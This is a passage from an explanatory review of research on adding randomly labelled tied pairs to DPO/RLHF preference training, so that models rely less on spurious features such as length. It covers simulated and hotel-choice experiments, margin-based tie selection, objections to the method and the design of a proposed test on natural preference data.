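of their former size. If spurious features vary five times as much in the ties, 10% ties reduce the weights to 64% and 30% ties to 32%. If they vary equally in both, 30% ties reduce the weights only to 70%. When there are several spurious features, the theorem does not promise an improvement for every possible change in the data. It only keeps the harm within the worst-case bound for training without ties.

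### From simulated data to hotel choices

The researchers tested the formula on linear models with five causal and five spurious features, trained on 8,000 pairs. The measured reductions matched the formula across 30 repetitions.

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) then passed the features through a random nonlinear function, so that no single input was purely causal or purely spurious, and trained a small neural network on the result. When they reversed the spurious correlations in the test data, the network trained without ties was right only about 25% of the time, worse than guessing, and its accuracy stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy on the reversed test data reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs. Ties had little visible effect on small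 training sets, where estimation error dominated, and they did not lower accuracy on data like the training data.

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read descriptions of two invented hotels and recommended one. Price, distance from the convention center, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with it (0.99). The ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, labeled at random. The table shows how often the model picked the better hotel.

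| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality that differed strongly in the irrelevant details. In non-informative ties, those details still followed quality, so the two hotels had similar details. Both kinds of tie helped, but informative ties helped much more when the correlations between the details and quality were reversed.

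The model with informative ties did better with reversed correlations than with none, perhaps because it still put a small weight on irrelevant details. When those details run almost exactly opposite to quality, this weight shrinks every margin but rarely changes its sign, whereas details that vary at random sometimes outweigh a small difference in quality.

The share of tied pairs is slightly unclear. The post gives it as 30%, but the paper gives α = 0.3, which by the paper's definition would mean 30% ordinary pairs and 70% ties.

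### Which ties help most

A balanced tie has no effect at a margin of zero, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose ties by the size of their margins. They first trained a model with DPO on ordinary pairs, then added the ties where its margin was largest in either direction and retrained from the start. Computing the margins only requires running the trained model and the reference model on each response, without knowing which features are spurious.

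The choice of ties made a large difference. With 500 ties in a new version of the hotel task, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% for ties with large margins and 74.6% for ties picked at random. Three hundred large-margin ties did better than 750 random ones.

Margin size is an imperfect guide because a tie can also increase a model's reliance on spurious features. When a tie lowers some weights, the ordinary pairs cause the others to readjust, and with several correlated features the net result can be worse. In the linear simulations, a formula that accounts for this readjustment predicted the direction of a single tie's effect 99.8% of the time, and every tie it predicted to be harmful was harmful. The formula needs the gradients and curvature of the loss, which take a lot of compute to calculate for a language model, and in the experiments the simple margin rule worked about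 as well or better.

Selecting by margin is safe here because the researchers built their ties to be equal in quality. If the ties are doubtful, a large margin may mean that one response is better, and selecting by margin would favour the pairs least suitable for random labels.

### Why ties hurt in other experiments

Ties slightly lowered the performance of plain DPO in the translation and summarization experiments by Chen and colleagues. The two results differ in three main ways:

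| | Translation and summaries | Hotel choices |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on ties | The response with the higher score wins | Random |
| Differences within ties | Whatever differed between responses with close scores | Features known to mislead the model |
| Measure of success | Quality of the text the model writes | Share of correct choices between two hotels |

The labels probably explain little, since reversing them on the summarization ties hardly changed the win rate.

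The measure of success matters more. Accuracy in choosing between two hotels depends only on which one the model ranks higher, so halving every margin would leave it unchanged. But in translation, ties produced smaller margins on clear pairs. Smaller margins keep a model closer to its reference model, which could lower the quality of its output without changing how it ranks most pairs.

The test data also differed. Chen and colleagues tested on the same kind of text they trained on, where a spurious feature may still help to predict quality, so ignoring it doesn't help and can make predictions worse. Ignoring it helps when the correlation breaks, which they did not test. Training on ties did make margins on unseen ties much less extreme, as expected. The two results are therefore compatible, and a developer who adds ties to plain DPO may get a model that is less easily misled but has learned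 less from the clear pairs.

### Objections to tie training

True ties may be hard to find. Thornley and colleagues reply that near-ties work almost as well and that the hotel experiment used them. They suggest giving annotators a tie button, and say that some companies seem to collect ties already and then leave them out of training. A language model could also change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and a judge could confirm this.

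Near-ties are harmless only if their small differences in quality are uncorrelated with the spurious feature. Suppose that in every near-tie the longer answer is longer by 1 and better by 0.2. Balanced labels then pull 0.2a + b towards zero, where a is the model's weight on quality and b is its weight on length. If a is positive, this makes b negative, and the model learns to penalize length.

Judges may also call two responses equal for spurious reasons. A judge who counts an extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality will call two answers equal when one is a unit longer and 0.2 units worse. Training on these ties pulls b towards 0.2a, which is the judge's own bias. This training improves a model that values length more than the judge does, but makes a less biased model worse. In a discussion of the post, the researchers accept that tie training cannot correct errors in the best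 available judgment. It can still help if careful judges identify the ties and quicker, more easily misled judges label the ordinary pairs.

Extra data could explain some of the gain, since the tie-trained hotel models saw the ties in addition to all the ordinary pairs. Thornley and colleagues point out that more ordinary pairs did not help the neural network, and that informative ties beat non-informative ones with the same amount of data. The second point is stronger because it comes from the same language model. But non-informative ties alone raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64% to 77%, and additional training could still explain that part of the gain. Training a hotel model on an equal number of extra ordinary pairs would show whether it does. The later comparison of selected and random ties holds the amount of data fixed and confirms that the content of the ties matters.

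A developer could also decide which response in each near-tie is slightly better and train on that preference. This would teach the model something about quality as well. Thornley and colleagues argue that the winners of slight preferences still tend to have more of the spurious feature, whereas random labels remove that tendency. Judging such close pairs also takes more work, and a judge with even a small bias towards longer answers will often pick the longer one. The closer the two responses are in quality, the less the model can learn about quality from the preference. The argument is reasonable when spurious features influence the judge, but neither paper tests it. With an unbiased judge, slight preferences could do as well as random labels or better.

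Another alternative is to train on pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Thornley and colleagues accept that these pairs are more effective per example, but the developer has to know which feature to target. Tie training can reduce the weight on any feature that differs between the tied responses, including ones the developer has not thought of. It also stops changing the weight when the margin reaches zero, while targeted pairs can push the weight below zero and teach the model to avoid long answers.

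They add that ties are nearly as effective when the spurious weight is large. This is true if each tie enters the data in both orders and the two records count as one example. If the model favours the longer response by a margin of 4, a tie in both orders pulls that margin down with a total strength of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for one targeted pair. Per training record, the tie has about half the effect.

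*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) combines the two ideas. It gives every tie a label that opposes the style of the chosen responses, and weights the ties so that the average style difference is zero at the start of training. This removes the mean bias at once, but not the leakage from correlations between style and facts. Because this leakage remains and the method can't guarantee where longer training would take the weights, it has to limit the amount of training.

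### What a test on natural preferences would need

The most natural test so far used real text with an artificial spurious feature. In the follow-up on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about the safety of responses, and counted the safe response as the better one. They then inserted emojis, usually more of them into the safe response, and made ties by pairing a safe response with a copy of itself without emojis. On test data where safe responses had fewer emojis, a model trained with 500 selected ties was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for one trained with 500 random ties. The researchers could remove the emojis without affecting safety, but length and flattery are harder to separate from quality, and they still list natural preference data as future work.

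A full test would start with pairs that people called equal, such as those in MultiPref on which "tie" was the most common vote. A researcher could use the individual votes to remove any pair on which some judges strongly preferred opposite responses. Careful judges would then need to check that the remaining pairs are equal in substance, not just in appearance.

All models in the test would train on the same ordinary pairs. One would also get ties with random labels, another the same ties labeled with a judge's slight preferences, and a third an equal number of extra ordinary pairs. Training them all for the same number of steps would separate the effect of the ties from the effect of more training.

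The test pairs would need to break a correlation in the training data, and their correct answers should not depend on judges who share the bias. Length bias is easy to test in mathematics, because a program can confirm that a short solution is right and a long one is wrong. Testing for flattery would require questions with known answers on which the user states a mistaken opinion. The researcher should also score the answers each model writes, since the translation results suggest that ties can improve a model's choices between responses and still make its own responses slightly worse.
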